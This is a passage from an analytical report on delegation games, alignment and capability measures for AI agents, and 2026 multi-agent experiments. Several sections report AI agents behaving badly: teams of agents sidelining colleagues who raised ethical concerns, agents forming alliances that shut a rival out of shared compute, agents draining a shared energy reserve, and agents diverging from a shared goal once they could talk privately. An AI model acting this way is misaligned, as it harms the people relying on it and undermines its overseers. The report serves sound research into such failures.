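We can remove the clash by reading IC as an agent's competence when it acts alone, taking the others' behaviour as given and trying to do well. CC then describes what the agents achieve together. A car that takes the beachfront to make room for the other car keeps its IC of 1, because it would have taken the Autobahn if it had acted alone.

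Sourbut and colleagues come close to this reading in their simulations. They use IC only to calculate w_ε, the welfare of the worst ε-equilibrium, and then keep every outcome whose welfare falls in the range that CC allows. They don't check whether each agent's strategy in that outcome is an ε-best response.

The bound on the principals' loss still holds after the change, because its proof uses only the inequality that defines CC, and that inequality does not depend on where ε came from (own derivation).

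But the repair has two drawbacks. IC now describes how the agent would have behaved in another setting, not the behaviour that produced the loss, and somebody has to choose that setting. In the fragile game from the section on the price of anarchy, an agent that picks B looks nearly perfect or incompetent depending on its partner.

The repair also lets CC fall below zero. Suppose both cars are perfectly competent alone, but each politely leaves the Autobahn to the other. Both then take the beachfront, where their welfare is 0. If they had acted selfishly, it would have been 3. Their CC would have to be −3 (own calculation). The algebra of the bound still works with that number, but CC no longer runs from 0 to 1.

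Under the literal definition, the polite cars each have an IC of 0 and their CC is 0. Their welfare is 4 below the maximum, and the formula attributes 3 of that to individual mistakes and 1 to missed cooperation. This seems backwards to me, because neither car misjudged the roads. They lacked a way to agree on who should yield.

### Defects in collective capability

Even with IC repaired, the definition of CC doesn't give a unique value. Agents have a CC of δ if and only if they achieve *at least* the corresponding level of welfare. Cars with a welfare of 3.5 achieve at least the levels for both 0.5 and 0.2, so both values qualify. The definition could use the largest qualifying value instead, but the simulations treat CC as a floor, so a batch of games with CC set to 0 can include agents that cooperate very well.

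If the worst equilibrium already gives maximal welfare, w\* − w0 is zero and every value of CC satisfies the definition. This happens in the route game if we give car 1 its passenger's payoffs and leave car 2's unchanged, since BA is then the only equilibrium and the best outcome for the cars. This ambiguity doesn't affect the bound, where CC is multiplied by zero, but it matters when we look for the causes of the loss.

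The game in which the bound was exactly right shows why. There, competent agents settle on AA, which is best for the agents but gives the principals 18 each instead of the 20 they would get at BB. CC is therefore undetermined, and the only visible fault is misalignment. If we repair the misalignment, AA is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 18. Agents with a latent ability to cooperate would move to BB together and recover the whole loss of 2, but agents without it could stay at AA and recover nothing (own calculations). How much of the loss we attribute to control therefore depends on an ability that we cannot observe in the original game.

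Agents' errors also limit the welfare that CC can guarantee. With errors, a CC of 1 guarantees only w\* − (w0 − w_ε), which is less than maximal welfare if errors can do damage. For example, if each car might take the wrong road up to half the time, w_ε is 2.75 and a CC of 1 guarantees 3.75 instead of 4 (own calculation).

In the fragile game, two agents with ICs of 0.95 can end up with 0.95 each instead of 100. Here w0 equals w\*, so CC is undetermined, and even a CC of 1 guarantees only 0.95. The formula therefore attributes the whole loss of 99.05 to individual mistakes.

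But we could easily call this a coordination failure, because each agent loses only 0.05 through its own choice, and correcting only one lowers their average from 0.95 to 0.5, while correcting both raises it to 100 (own calculations).

### Repairing the route game in two orders

To test the claim about causes, we can repair one thing at a time and see how much each repair recovers. The passengers' welfare at AA is 2.5, out of a possible 5. Repairing control means giving each car its own passenger's payoffs. Repairing cooperation means letting the cars choose whatever maximises their joint welfare. Both repairs run into ties, which we first resolve against the passengers (own calculations):

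| | Cars don't cooperate | Cars cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cars | AA, welfare 2.5 | AB, welfare 3 |
| Faithful cars | AB, welfare 3 | BA, welfare 5 |

If we repair control first, the passengers gain 0.5, and repairing cooperation afterwards gains another 2. So 0.5 of the loss seems to come from control and 2 from cooperation. If we repair cooperation first, 0.5 seems to come from cooperation and 2 from control. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 2.5.

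This problem is familiar from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain why an average, such as the average wage, differs between two groups. It divides the difference into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics translate into outcomes. To calculate the first part, we have to assume that characteristics translate into outcomes as they do in one group or the other, and the answer depends on which group we pick.

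Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. In one set of intensive-care patients, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. With women as the reference group, differences in condition at admission explained 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, they explained −0.7 points, so they seemed to favour men slightly, although this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reversals were more common with more flexible models. Of 139 subsets of the patients, 27 had a reversed sign somewhere with linear regression, and 76 did with a large pretrained model. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level.

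### Averaging over the orders

A popular response is to average the split over all possible orders of repair, which gives the Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies this to financial forecasts. When old inputs are replaced with new ones, each input's share of the change in the forecast depends on the order of replacement, though the shares always add up to the whole change. The averaged shares also add up to the whole change, and they don't depend on any one order.

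For the route game, the Shapley value of each repair is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so control and cooperation each get half the loss. Any rule that treats the two repairs symmetrically must give this answer, because the passengers' welfare is 3 after either repair alone, so the equal split is not a finding.

The answer also changes if we resolve the ties differently. Faithful cars that avoid weakly dominated strategies go to BA instead of AB. Cooperating cars also choose BA if we first calibrate them, or if they happen to settle the tie that way. That gives four cases (own calculations):

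| Faithful cars reach | Cooperating cars reach | Control's share, control first | Control's share, cooperation first | Control's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | AB | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| BA | AB | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| AB | BA | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| BA | BA | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

Control's share of the loss ranges from 10% to 90%, depending on how we break ties in the cars' payoffs. The two cases with a share of 1.25 differ in how many repairs the passengers need. If both ties are broken against the passengers, they need both repairs, because either one alone recovers only a fifth of the loss. If both ties are broken in their favor, either repair alone recovers the whole loss, so the other is unnecessary.

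Dividing the repairs more finely changes the result again. We could count control over car 1 and control over car 2 as separate repairs, which makes three instead of two, with ties still broken against the passengers. Repairing car 1 alone brings the passengers' welfare to 5, because car 1 leaves the Autobahn and car 2 stays on it. If we then repair car 2 as well, the guaranteed welfare falls to 3. The original car 2 prefers the Autobahn even when car 1 is on it, and this slight disloyalty ruled out AB. Averaged over the six possible orders, the shares are 1.92 for car 1, −0.33 for car 2 and 0.92 for cooperation (own calculations). Control as a whole now gets 1.58 instead of 1.25, although the game has not changed.

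Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averages for a related reason. If a factor's share is positive in one direction and negative in the other, the average blends two questionable numbers and hides the disagreement. In their hospital example, the average would attribute 0.7 points (own calculation) to admission differences, a figure that neither direction supports. They recommend reporting both directions instead.

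### Keeping the interaction separate

The alternative is to leave undivided whatever the repairs achieve only together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) discusses a proposal by Biewen to give each factor only the effect it has on its own and to report the rest as an interaction term. The paper uses the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A decomposition that adds one ingredient at a time attributes the pleasure of drinking the coffee to whichever it adds last.

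With ties against the passengers, the route game's loss becomes

2.5 = 0.5 (control alone) + 0.5 (cooperation alone) + 1.5 (interaction)

With both ties in their favour, it becomes 2.5 + 2.5 − 2.5 (own calculations). The sign of the interaction shows whether the repairs depend on each other or duplicate each other. The Shapley value loses this information because it gives half the interaction to each side.

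I think this describes the loss more accurately, but it doesn't answer the original question. In the first case, 60% of the loss belongs to neither control nor cooperation. The numbers also still depend on the rule for ties.

The proof of the bound contains another exact division. At AA, replacing the passengers' payoffs with the cars' accounts for 1.17 of the regret, and what the cars value, converted into passenger payoff, accounts for the other 1.33. This division needs no order of repair and no rule for ties. It describes how the two sets of payoffs differ between AA and BA, but it doesn't predict what a repair would achieve, since repairing control recovers either 0.5 or 2.5. With the Euclidean norm, the figures become 1.19 and 1.31 (own calculations).

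### Agency loss as a rival account

Economists had a theory of delegation failures long before anyone wrote about delegation games. In 1976, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Jensen and Meckling divided the costs of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on offering assurances, and a residual loss. The residual loss is the value destroyed because the agent still doesn't decide as the principal would have. With AI agents it can arise even without a conflict of interest, for example because the principal couldn't fully specify the goal or because the agent relied on a source the principal would have rejected.

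Applying this idea to each passenger separately gives passenger 1 a residual loss of 2, because with car 2 on the Autobahn he would have taken the beachfront and got 4 instead of 2. Passenger 2 has no residual loss, because with car 1 on the Autobahn he gets 3 on either road. The average residual loss is therefore 1. The other 1.5 of the average loss comes from passenger 2's shortfall of 3 (own calculations). Car 1 caused that shortfall, but passenger 2 has no agency relationship with car 1, so neither passenger's residual loss includes it.

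*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) counts coordination mistakes as a source of agency loss. It defines agency loss as the value of the behaviour that best fits the principal's mandate minus the value of the behaviour the agent chose, both judged by the mandate. The other four sources it lists are mistakes in information, in adaptation, in translating the mandate and in respecting the limits of the agent's authority. The theory is meant for personal assistants, and the paper reports no experiments.

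Ferreira declines to add up the five sources. They are "classified, not summed" because they can overlap and we can't always measure them separately. This caution also makes sense in the route game, where most of the loss would fall into an overlap.

The coordination source is narrower than a cooperation failure, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, a faithful agent that defects serves its principal best, whatever the other agent does. Judged by its own principal's payoffs, each agent has an agency loss of 0, yet the principals lose 2 each (own calculation). An agent can have a coordination loss in Ferreira's sense only if it could have served its principal better by acting differently itself. A mandate that allowed binding agreements might let it do so, but would also change the available behaviours.

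*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes the principal-agent model for systems of AI agents in general. In these systems, a human or machine supervisor hands subtasks to other agents and combines the results. The agents know things that the supervisor can't easily check, such as their own reasoning and the contents of their context windows, and their goals may differ from the supervisor's. The result is agency loss. In this model, an AI system that secretly pursues its own aims resembles an employee who shirks while nobody is watching, or a used-car seller who hides a defect until after the sale.

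This view is attractive because economics already has remedies. In one example, a mine owner can't see how hard an employee works. A $100 bonus for a successful find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee, which raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

I don't think the proposal covers delegation games, and Rauba and colleagues don't claim that it covers rival principals. They define a multi-agent system as agents working towards a shared goal, and the objections they answer concern rationality, hidden information and the availability of good incentive schemes. When there is one supervisor, any shortfall is by definition a loss to that supervisor, but with two passengers there is no single person to whom every shortfall must be a loss.

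We could invent a planner whose payoff is the passengers' average welfare. The whole 2.5 would then be agency loss, so there would be nothing to split. But the planner would still need to know whether to reprogram the cars or help them cooperate.

A loss can also occur without hidden information or conflicting goals, even with a single principal. Suppose one supervisor employs the two drivers with identical preferences and shares their payoffs. If they settle on the beachfront instead of the Autobahn, the supervisor gets 1 instead of 3. A bonus for good results wouldn't help, because each driver already does best by staying where the other is.

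### Splitting the game instead of the loss

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai took a different approach in 2013. They split the payoffs of a two-player game into two simpler games. In the common-interest part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the zero-sum part, each gets half the difference between his own payoff and the other's. The two parts add up to the original payoffs at every outcome, and no order of calculation is involved. For the cars, they are (own calculations):

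| Outcome | Common-interest part (each car) | Zero-sum part (car 1, car 2) |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 0, 0 |
| AB | 4 | 2, −2 |
| BA | 4 | −2, 2 |
| BB | 0 | 0, 0 |

This explains the traffic jam quite well. Each car would avoid the other's road if it had only the common-interest payoffs, but would take the Autobahn whatever the other did if it had only the zero-sum payoffs. When car 2 is on the Autobahn, joining it lowers car 1's common-interest payoff by 1 but raises its zero-sum payoff by 2, so car 1 joins.

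Kalai and Kalai used the split to define the coco value (short for cooperative-competitive), a proposal for what two players should get if they cooperate and can pay each other. Each player receives the best common-interest payoff plus the payoff that player could guarantee in the zero-sum part. The cars would get 4 each. The passengers would get 4.5 and 5.5, which they could achieve if they chose BA and passenger 2 paid 0.5 to passenger 1 (own calculations).

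But the split can't divide a welfare loss. The zero-sum payoffs always cancel, so welfare depends only on the common-interest part, and the entire loss would be assigned to that part even though the zero-sum part drives the cars to AA. The split also applies to only one game at a time. Splitting the cars' payoffs shows the conflict between the cars, and splitting the passengers' payoffs shows how little the passengers conflict, but neither measures how badly the cars represent the passengers. And because the split adds payoffs across players, it depends on the scales of those payoffs, as CA does.

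### What survives

IA is independent of the other measures because we can change what the principals want without changing what the agents do. IC and CC are harder to separate because both describe the same play by the agents.

The bound doesn't need that pair, because it still holds if we replace the whole bracket in its cooperation term with the agents' actual welfare regret, w\* − w(σ). Sourbut and colleagues do this in their simulation of 100,000 games. We then no longer have to decide whether a car on the beachfront was making a mistake or giving way. We can still say how far the agents fell short by their own payoffs, and how far those payoffs differ from the principals'.

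In some games, the loss has a single source. If every agent has its principal's preferences and the agents are calibrated, the principals' regret is exactly r times the agents' regret (own derivation). The agents' preferences contain no control failure, so the whole loss comes from how they play, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With one principal and one agent, the whole loss comes from control. The source is less clear when several agents have no regret of their own, because repairing their preferences may expose a weakness in cooperation that didn't matter before.

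For cases in between, we can report the result of each repair instead of splitting the loss. In the route game, the passengers' welfare is 2.5 now, 3 to 5 with faithful cars, 3 to 5 with cooperating cars, and 5 with cars that are both faithful and cooperating. Someone who can make only one repair should compare the two middle ranges and find out what decides the ties.

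## Estimating the measures from observed behaviour

The calculations so far relied on payoff tables that nobody would have in practice. At best, we would have a record of what the agents did and how well everyone fared. Sourbut and colleagues ask how much such a record reveals about each of their four measures. They assume that every entry gives one outcome, together with the payoffs that all the agents and principals got from it. Each measure needs something different from the record:

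| Measure | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's and its principal's payoffs at a range of outcomes |
| Collective alignment (CA) | All the agents' payoffs at a range of outcomes |
| Individual capability (IC) | The agent acting alone, with its better and worse options against each choice the others might make |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents acting together, including their best and worst joint results |

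### Why alignment is easier to estimate

To estimate IA or CA, we apply the usual formula to the outcomes in the record and ignore the rest. Suppose the record for the route game lacks BB, which sensible cars avoid. With the Euclidean norm, IA is then 0.21 instead of 0.24 for car 1, and 0.88 instead of 0.90 for car 2. The error is larger with the maximum norm, because it depends on extreme payoffs and BB is the worst outcome for both cars. IA falls from 1/3 to 0 for car 1 and from 5/6 to 3/4 for car 2 (own calculations).

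The Euclidean estimate depends on the correlation between two players' payoffs, which can be estimated from relatively few outcomes. A random sample of 100 outcomes estimates the correlation about as accurately in a game of 10,000 outcomes as in one of 1,000. If the true correlation is 0.5, a sample of that size typically gives an error in IA of about 0.04 (own calculation, for normally distributed payoffs).

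The sample has to cover the game's possible outcomes, but competent cars only ever reach AA. Somebody would have to ask the passengers about journeys that never happened and work out the cars' payoffs for those journeys too.

### Two estimators for capability

Capability is harder to estimate because we have to compare what agents got with what they could have got. If a car's steering has jammed towards the beachfront, we never observe the payoff it would have got on the Autobahn. Similarly, if we only see the cars cooperating, we can't tell how well each would do alone.

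Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that we see the agents both alone, each pursuing its own payoff, and together. They also assume that no payoff is negative. Their estimators are:

CC estimate = lowest welfare seen together / highest welfare seen together

IC estimate = lowest value of (payoff the agent got / best payoff seen for it against the same choices by the others)

The argument for the CC estimate runs as follows:

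1. By the definition of CC, agents acting together reach a welfare between w_ε + CC · (w\* − w0) and w_ε + (w\* − w0), where w_ε is the welfare of the worst ε-equilibrium.
2. If the record is long and varied enough, it contains both ends of this range. The estimate is then the lower end divided by the upper end.
3. Since w_ε is not negative, subtracting it from the top and the bottom of this fraction can't make the fraction larger. What remains is CC · (w\* − w0) / (w\* − w0), which is CC.

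The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true CC. The argument for IC is the same, with the agent's worst available payoff in place of w_ε. Both estimators remain upper bounds however much data is collected. A longer record can only lower the worst result seen and raise the best one, so the estimates fall towards a limit that may still be far above the true values.

For competent agents, the limit has a simple form (own derivation):

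CC estimate = CC + (1 − CC) / PoA

where PoA is the price of anarchy. Agents with a CC of 0 get an estimate of 1/PoA. In the Traveller's Dilemma with claims up to $99 this is about 0.01, which is close to the truth. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 0.33. The estimator does worst in games where selfish play costs little.

### Testing the estimators on the route game

The cars' price of anarchy is 4/3. If competent cars guarantee nothing beyond their equilibrium, their true CC is 0. If the record contains AA, AB and BA, the lowest welfare is 3 and the highest is 4, so the estimated CC is 0.75. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the estimate to 13/14, or 0.93, even though it changes no preferences or choices (own calculations).

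Even the estimate of 0.75 depends on the cars sometimes reaching AB and BA. If they always drive to AA and get stuck in the jam, the record contains only one level of welfare, so the estimate is 3/3 = 1. Cars that always avoid the jam by driving to BA get the same perfect score.

Overestimating CC is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the bound on the principals' loss shrinks as CC rises. Suppose each passenger had exactly his car's payoffs, so that the whole bound came from the cooperation term. The passengers lose 1 at AA, but the formula would give a maximum loss of 0.25 for a CC of 0.75, 0.07 for 0.93, and zero for 1 (own calculations). To keep the guarantee valid, we would need estimates that err on the low side.

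There is a better use for the same kind of data (own derivation). The agents' selfish play shows their welfare without cooperation, so we can subtract the lowest welfare seen alone from both numbers:

(lowest together − lowest alone) / (highest together − lowest alone)

This estimate equals CC exactly if the record made alone includes the worst ε-equilibrium and the record made together includes both ends of its range. For the cars it gives (3 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 0, and adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change the result. For cars that always drive to AA it gives 0/0, which is undefined but at least can't be mistaken for a high score. With a shorter record, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a safe lower limit.

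The IC estimator has a similar problem. A car that always picks the worse road has an IC of 0. Against another car on the Autobahn, it gets 2 out of a possible 3, a ratio of 0.67. Against one on the beachfront, it gets 0 out of 6. The estimator takes the lower ratio and correctly returns 0, but only if the record includes the second situation, which a competent partner would never produce. Adding 10 to every payoff changes the ratios to 0.92 and 0.63, so the estimate can't fall below 0.63 however much data there is. The car with the jammed steering gets 2 out of 2, a perfect score (own calculations).

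Sourbut and colleagues tested all four estimates on 100 randomly generated games, ranging from about 10 to 10,000 outcomes. They compared the mean absolute errors and found alignment far easier to infer than capability. The derivation partly explains this, since an upper bound stays too high however long the record gets. They leave open whether stronger assumptions or a different set-up would give better estimates of capability.

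### Preferences and irrationality look alike

Even the alignment estimates assume that the record lists the agents' payoffs. A principal can report his own preferences, but we would usually have to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of pursuing them, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the measures. Car 2 always takes the Autobahn, which fits the payoffs in the table if the car is perfectly competent. It fits equally well if we reverse the sign of every payoff and assume that the car always picks the road it likes least. Car 2 has an IA of 5/6 and an IC of 1 in the first case, and scores 0 on both in the second (own calculation).

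Watching car 2 in other games wouldn't help, because the two reversals cancel in every game. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help either, because "always does the worst thing by the opposite payoffs" is hardly more complicated than "always does the best thing". Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need to assume something about how the agent errs, and that we can't get that assumption from its behaviour.

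Even if we assume that car 2 is competent, its behaviour leaves much about the payoffs open. Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied this problem in 2015 under the name of inverse game theory, which means working back from equilibrium play to payoffs that would explain it. In the route game, we can infer from seeing AA only that neither car would gain by switching alone. That gives us one comparison between two of each car's four payoffs.

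Observing AA limits car 1's IA to between 0 and 1/2 with the maximum norm, because passenger 1 strictly prefers BA to AA and the car evidently doesn't. Passenger 2 is indifferent between AA and AB, the two outcomes car 2 chose between, so the observation is consistent with any IA from 0 to 1 for car 2 (own calculations). To determine car 2's IA, we would have to see it choose when car 1 is on the beachfront. We would also have to learn how it ranks outcomes that differ only in where car 1 goes, and it never chooses between those.

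### Estimating the price of anarchy by simulation

Estimation is easier if we can run the game ourselves and make the agents play any combination of strategies. Researchers in empirical game theory do this with simulators whose results vary from run to run. They sample each combination until they know its payoffs to within a chosen error, then analyse the estimated game. In 2023, Cyrus Cousins and colleagues extended this approach from finding equilibria to estimating other properties of a game. Sourbut and colleagues cite this work in connection with the price of anarchy.

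This works well in the route game. If every estimated payoff is within 0.1 of the truth, AA is still the only equilibrium, and the estimated price of anarchy is between 1.26 and 1.41, compared with a true value of 1.33 (own calculation).

The fragile game from the section on the price of anarchy is much more sensitive to estimation errors. Its true price of anarchy is 1, but when both agents choose B, each gets 0.95 and would gain only 0.05 by switching. If we overestimate the 0.95 by 0.025 and underestimate the payoff from switching by the same amount, this pair of choices looks like an equilibrium, and the estimated price of anarchy is over 100 (own calculation). The estimate of maximal welfare is never off by more than the largest payoff error, but the estimated worst equilibrium can be completely different from the true one. An analyst should therefore report how the estimate varies over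 all the games that fit the samples.

Simulation also doesn't explain the agents' own payoffs, because it measures whatever payoffs the experimenter writes into the simulator. Experiments with language models have the same limitation, since researchers state an objective in the prompt but can't be sure that the model pursues it.

### A team that serves one client

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of language-model agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Several of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models. They based ten tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In these, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted to grow. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding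 which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In every task, worse conduct could bring better business results. For example, news articles containing misinformation had higher expected view counts.

Every result got a business score and an ethics score. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well the proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap, which was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale with refusals and 2.27 without. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

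The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and the agents assigned to them stopped considering ethics. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and left those agents off later messages.

All the agents worked for one client, so there were no rival principals, and the client even did better with a team. The loss falls on whoever wants the published principles followed, so in this report's terms it is a control failure of the team as a whole. But it was caused by bad coordination inside the team. A model with one agent per principal cannot represent a control failure that arises this way.

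Shen and colleagues came close to measuring individual alignment first, because they ran the same model alone on the same tasks. They also repeated the experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and fitted a regression with terms for working in a team, for the newer model and for the combination of the two. The table gives the results for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1 (the last two columns are own calculations from their coefficients):

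| Setting | Team's ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Gain from newer model, single agent | Gain from newer model, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | 0.066 | 0.504 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | 0.024 | 0.171 |

In the consultancy tasks, the two models behaved almost alike when they worked alone, but their teams differed by half the scale. Testing only single agents would have missed nearly all of this difference, perhaps partly because they already scored close to the top. Still, a model's high score when it sees the whole task is weak evidence of how it will behave when it sees only a piece. The gap between single agents and teams also depended on the model family. It was similarly large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini generally didn't show it.

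In another experiment, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations and varied how many agents were told to ignore ethics. A larger share of agents without that instruction raised the ethics score and lowered the business score, while organisational structure mattered less. This experiment comes closest to varying alignment on purpose, but the researchers varied it through the prompt and did not first test how each agent behaved.

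### Three agents and one processor

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents with rival objectives, A, B and C, shared a single graphics processor. Each had to run a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour afterwards. Each agent started with $180 and earned $500 for finishing its first stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue, either for free or for a fee of $80.

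Huang and colleagues ran six trials. In four of them, A used this option after its first stage, always for C, although B was next in line. C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. When the option was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished and B did not. With the fee, the alliance was shorter, and there were fewer cases in which some agents used up the cheap hours and shut another out.

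This looks like a cooperation failure between agents with separate objectives, although A and C cooperated well with each other. Whether the group lost anything depends on how we measure welfare. If the agents had kept to the original queue, all three would have finished their first stage after 18 cheap hours, but none could have finished the job, because the second stage would have cost $600 and each agent had $500. The alliance finished two jobs, the most possible with 20 cheap hours, but earned two first-stage bonuses instead of three.

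With the fee, A and C used only 16 cheap hours but left too few for B's first stage, and only A finished. This isn't a failure under Huang and colleagues' definition, because some cheap hours remained, but fewer jobs got done (own calculations).

Huang and colleagues didn't test beforehand whether each agent pursued the profit its prompt described. In one trial, agent A noted that both of its options gave it the same profit and chose the one that would unsettle its competitors. That choice may have been shrewd, or it may have reflected a preference nobody asked for. As in the route game, how much another party lost depended on how the agent broke a tie in its own payoffs. Six trials across two conditions are also too few to say how often any of this would happen.

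### Four agents and a shared reserve

The clearest benchmark comes from *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, four copies of one language model each managed a household that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. Each could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. There were 180 runs of 24 rounds each, with models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families.

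The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled and kept the households' demand fixed. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, as a share of that half, and averaged it over the run. When demand was at or below the fastest refill rate, the gap was zero or close to it. When demand was 10% above that rate, the three families' average gaps ranged from 0.132 to 0.355, and at 20% above, from 0.394 to 0.576.

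The agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible demand or contributing more. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner choosing one policy for all four households, based on their combined service, would have a gap of zero in every condition. They call the agents' result a coordination failure.

The second benchmark makes that label doubtful. It estimates an equilibrium in which each household acts only in its own interest. If a household values each round at 95% of the one before, this selfish equilibrium also has a gap of zero. At 90%, it has gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, almost exactly the language models' highest averages.

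Patient, competent agents would therefore have preserved the reserve even if they were entirely selfish. If the principals were patient, the loss came from agents that either cared too little about later rounds (misalignment) or failed to think ahead (a lack of individual capability). The reserve levels can't distinguish these two causes, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

A third explanation is that the agents made a reasonable guess about how long the run would last, since nobody had told them. An agent that expects a 10% chance of the run ending after each round should discount future payoffs by 10% per round (own calculation). The equilibrium is also only approximate, and a worse one may exist, in which case the original label could still be right.

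An additional experiment would help, in which one agent has a private reserve a quarter of the size, with the same refill rate and one household's demand. Demand would still be 20% above the fastest refill rate (own calculation), but the agent would have nobody to coordinate with. If it drained its own reserve as well, a failure to cooperate couldn't be the explanation.

### Measuring the individuals first

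Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, discusses four studies of groups of AI agents, including the one by Shen and colleagues, and remarks that "none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before interacting." The same is true of the experiments on the processor and the energy reserve. Großmann also argues that a harmful outcome alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to do none. So unless we measure the agents' alignment before they interact, we can't tell whether interaction made them misaligned or revealed that they already were.

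Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured individual agents before groups, though they measured bias rather than alignment with a principal. In their game, pairs of agents from a larger group each choose one of two words and score if the words match. They recorded which word a model preferred before it had any history of play, then let groups play until they agreed.

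Groups sometimes strengthened the individual preference, sometimes developed a preference that individuals lacked, and sometimes reversed it. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but in groups, two settled on one word and two on the other.

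Individual behaviour can predict group behaviour when the measurements include how agents react to one another. Flint and colleagues also recorded how each model responds to every possible memory of its last five encounters, and simulations built from these responses closely matched groups of real models. The first choice was a poor predictor because it left out these reactions. The IC estimator needs a similar record of the agent's response to everything the others might do.

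| Study | Whose objectives? | Did anyone measure individual alignment first? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One client's, within the developer's principles | Partly, by running the model alone on the same tasks | Control, through poor coordination in the team |
| Huang and colleagues | Three rival agents' | No | Cooperation, if excluding B counts as a loss |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Four separate households' | No | Unclear, since patient selfish agents would have avoided it |
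| Flint and colleagues | None, because either word is equally good | They measured bias, not alignment | None by these measures |

### A two-by-two experiment

To measure both kinds of failure, an experiment has to vary them separately, with agents that are either aligned or misaligned and either able or unable to coordinate. A version with language models could use the route game:

1. Fix the passengers' payoffs in advance and assign one agent to each passenger.
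2. Instruct half of the pairs of agents to pursue their passengers' payoffs and the other half to pursue the cars' payoffs.
3. Test each agent by itself before any play. Its choices between outcomes, and between gambles over outcomes, give an estimate of IA. Its choice of road for each announced choice by the other car gives an estimate of IC.
4. Let half of the pairs of each kind exchange messages and make agreements that the game enforces. The others choose at the same time without any contact.
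5. Record the passengers' welfare in all four conditions.

As with the two repairs in the previous section, we would expect a welfare of 2.5 with neither repair, 3 to 5 with one and 5 with both. A regression like the one Shen and colleagues used would estimate the effect of each repair and the interaction between them. Since the credit each repair gets depends on which comes first, researchers should report the average welfare for all four combinations of repairs.

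The experimenter can remove the ties that cause the range from 3 to 5. For instance, if passenger 1 got 3.1 instead of 3 at BB, BA would be the only equilibrium for faithful agents. The experimenter also has to calibrate the agents, or cooperating agents may still choose AB.

The test in step 3 is essential because a prompt may not produce the preferences it describes. Some of the single agents in the consultancy tasks refused, for example. It's safer to classify agents by their measured IA than by their instructions. The test assumes that an agent picks what it prefers when the choice is easy. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, but it seems mild for a choice between two clearly described outcomes.

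Communication may change what the agents want as well as what they can achieve together. In one study that Großmann discusses, agents with a shared cooperative objective began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately. Researchers should therefore repeat the alignment test after the agents have communicated. They could also add a fifth condition in which a single agent chooses both roads for both passengers. If that agent misses BA, the fault lies in its preferences or competence, since it has nobody to cooperate with.

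Such an experiment would need more runs than the one with the shared processor. If the passengers' welfare has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, three runs in each condition would estimate the interaction with a standard error of 1.15, and the interaction predicted with unfavourable ties is only 1.5. Sixteen runs in each condition would reduce the standard error to 0.5 (own calculations).
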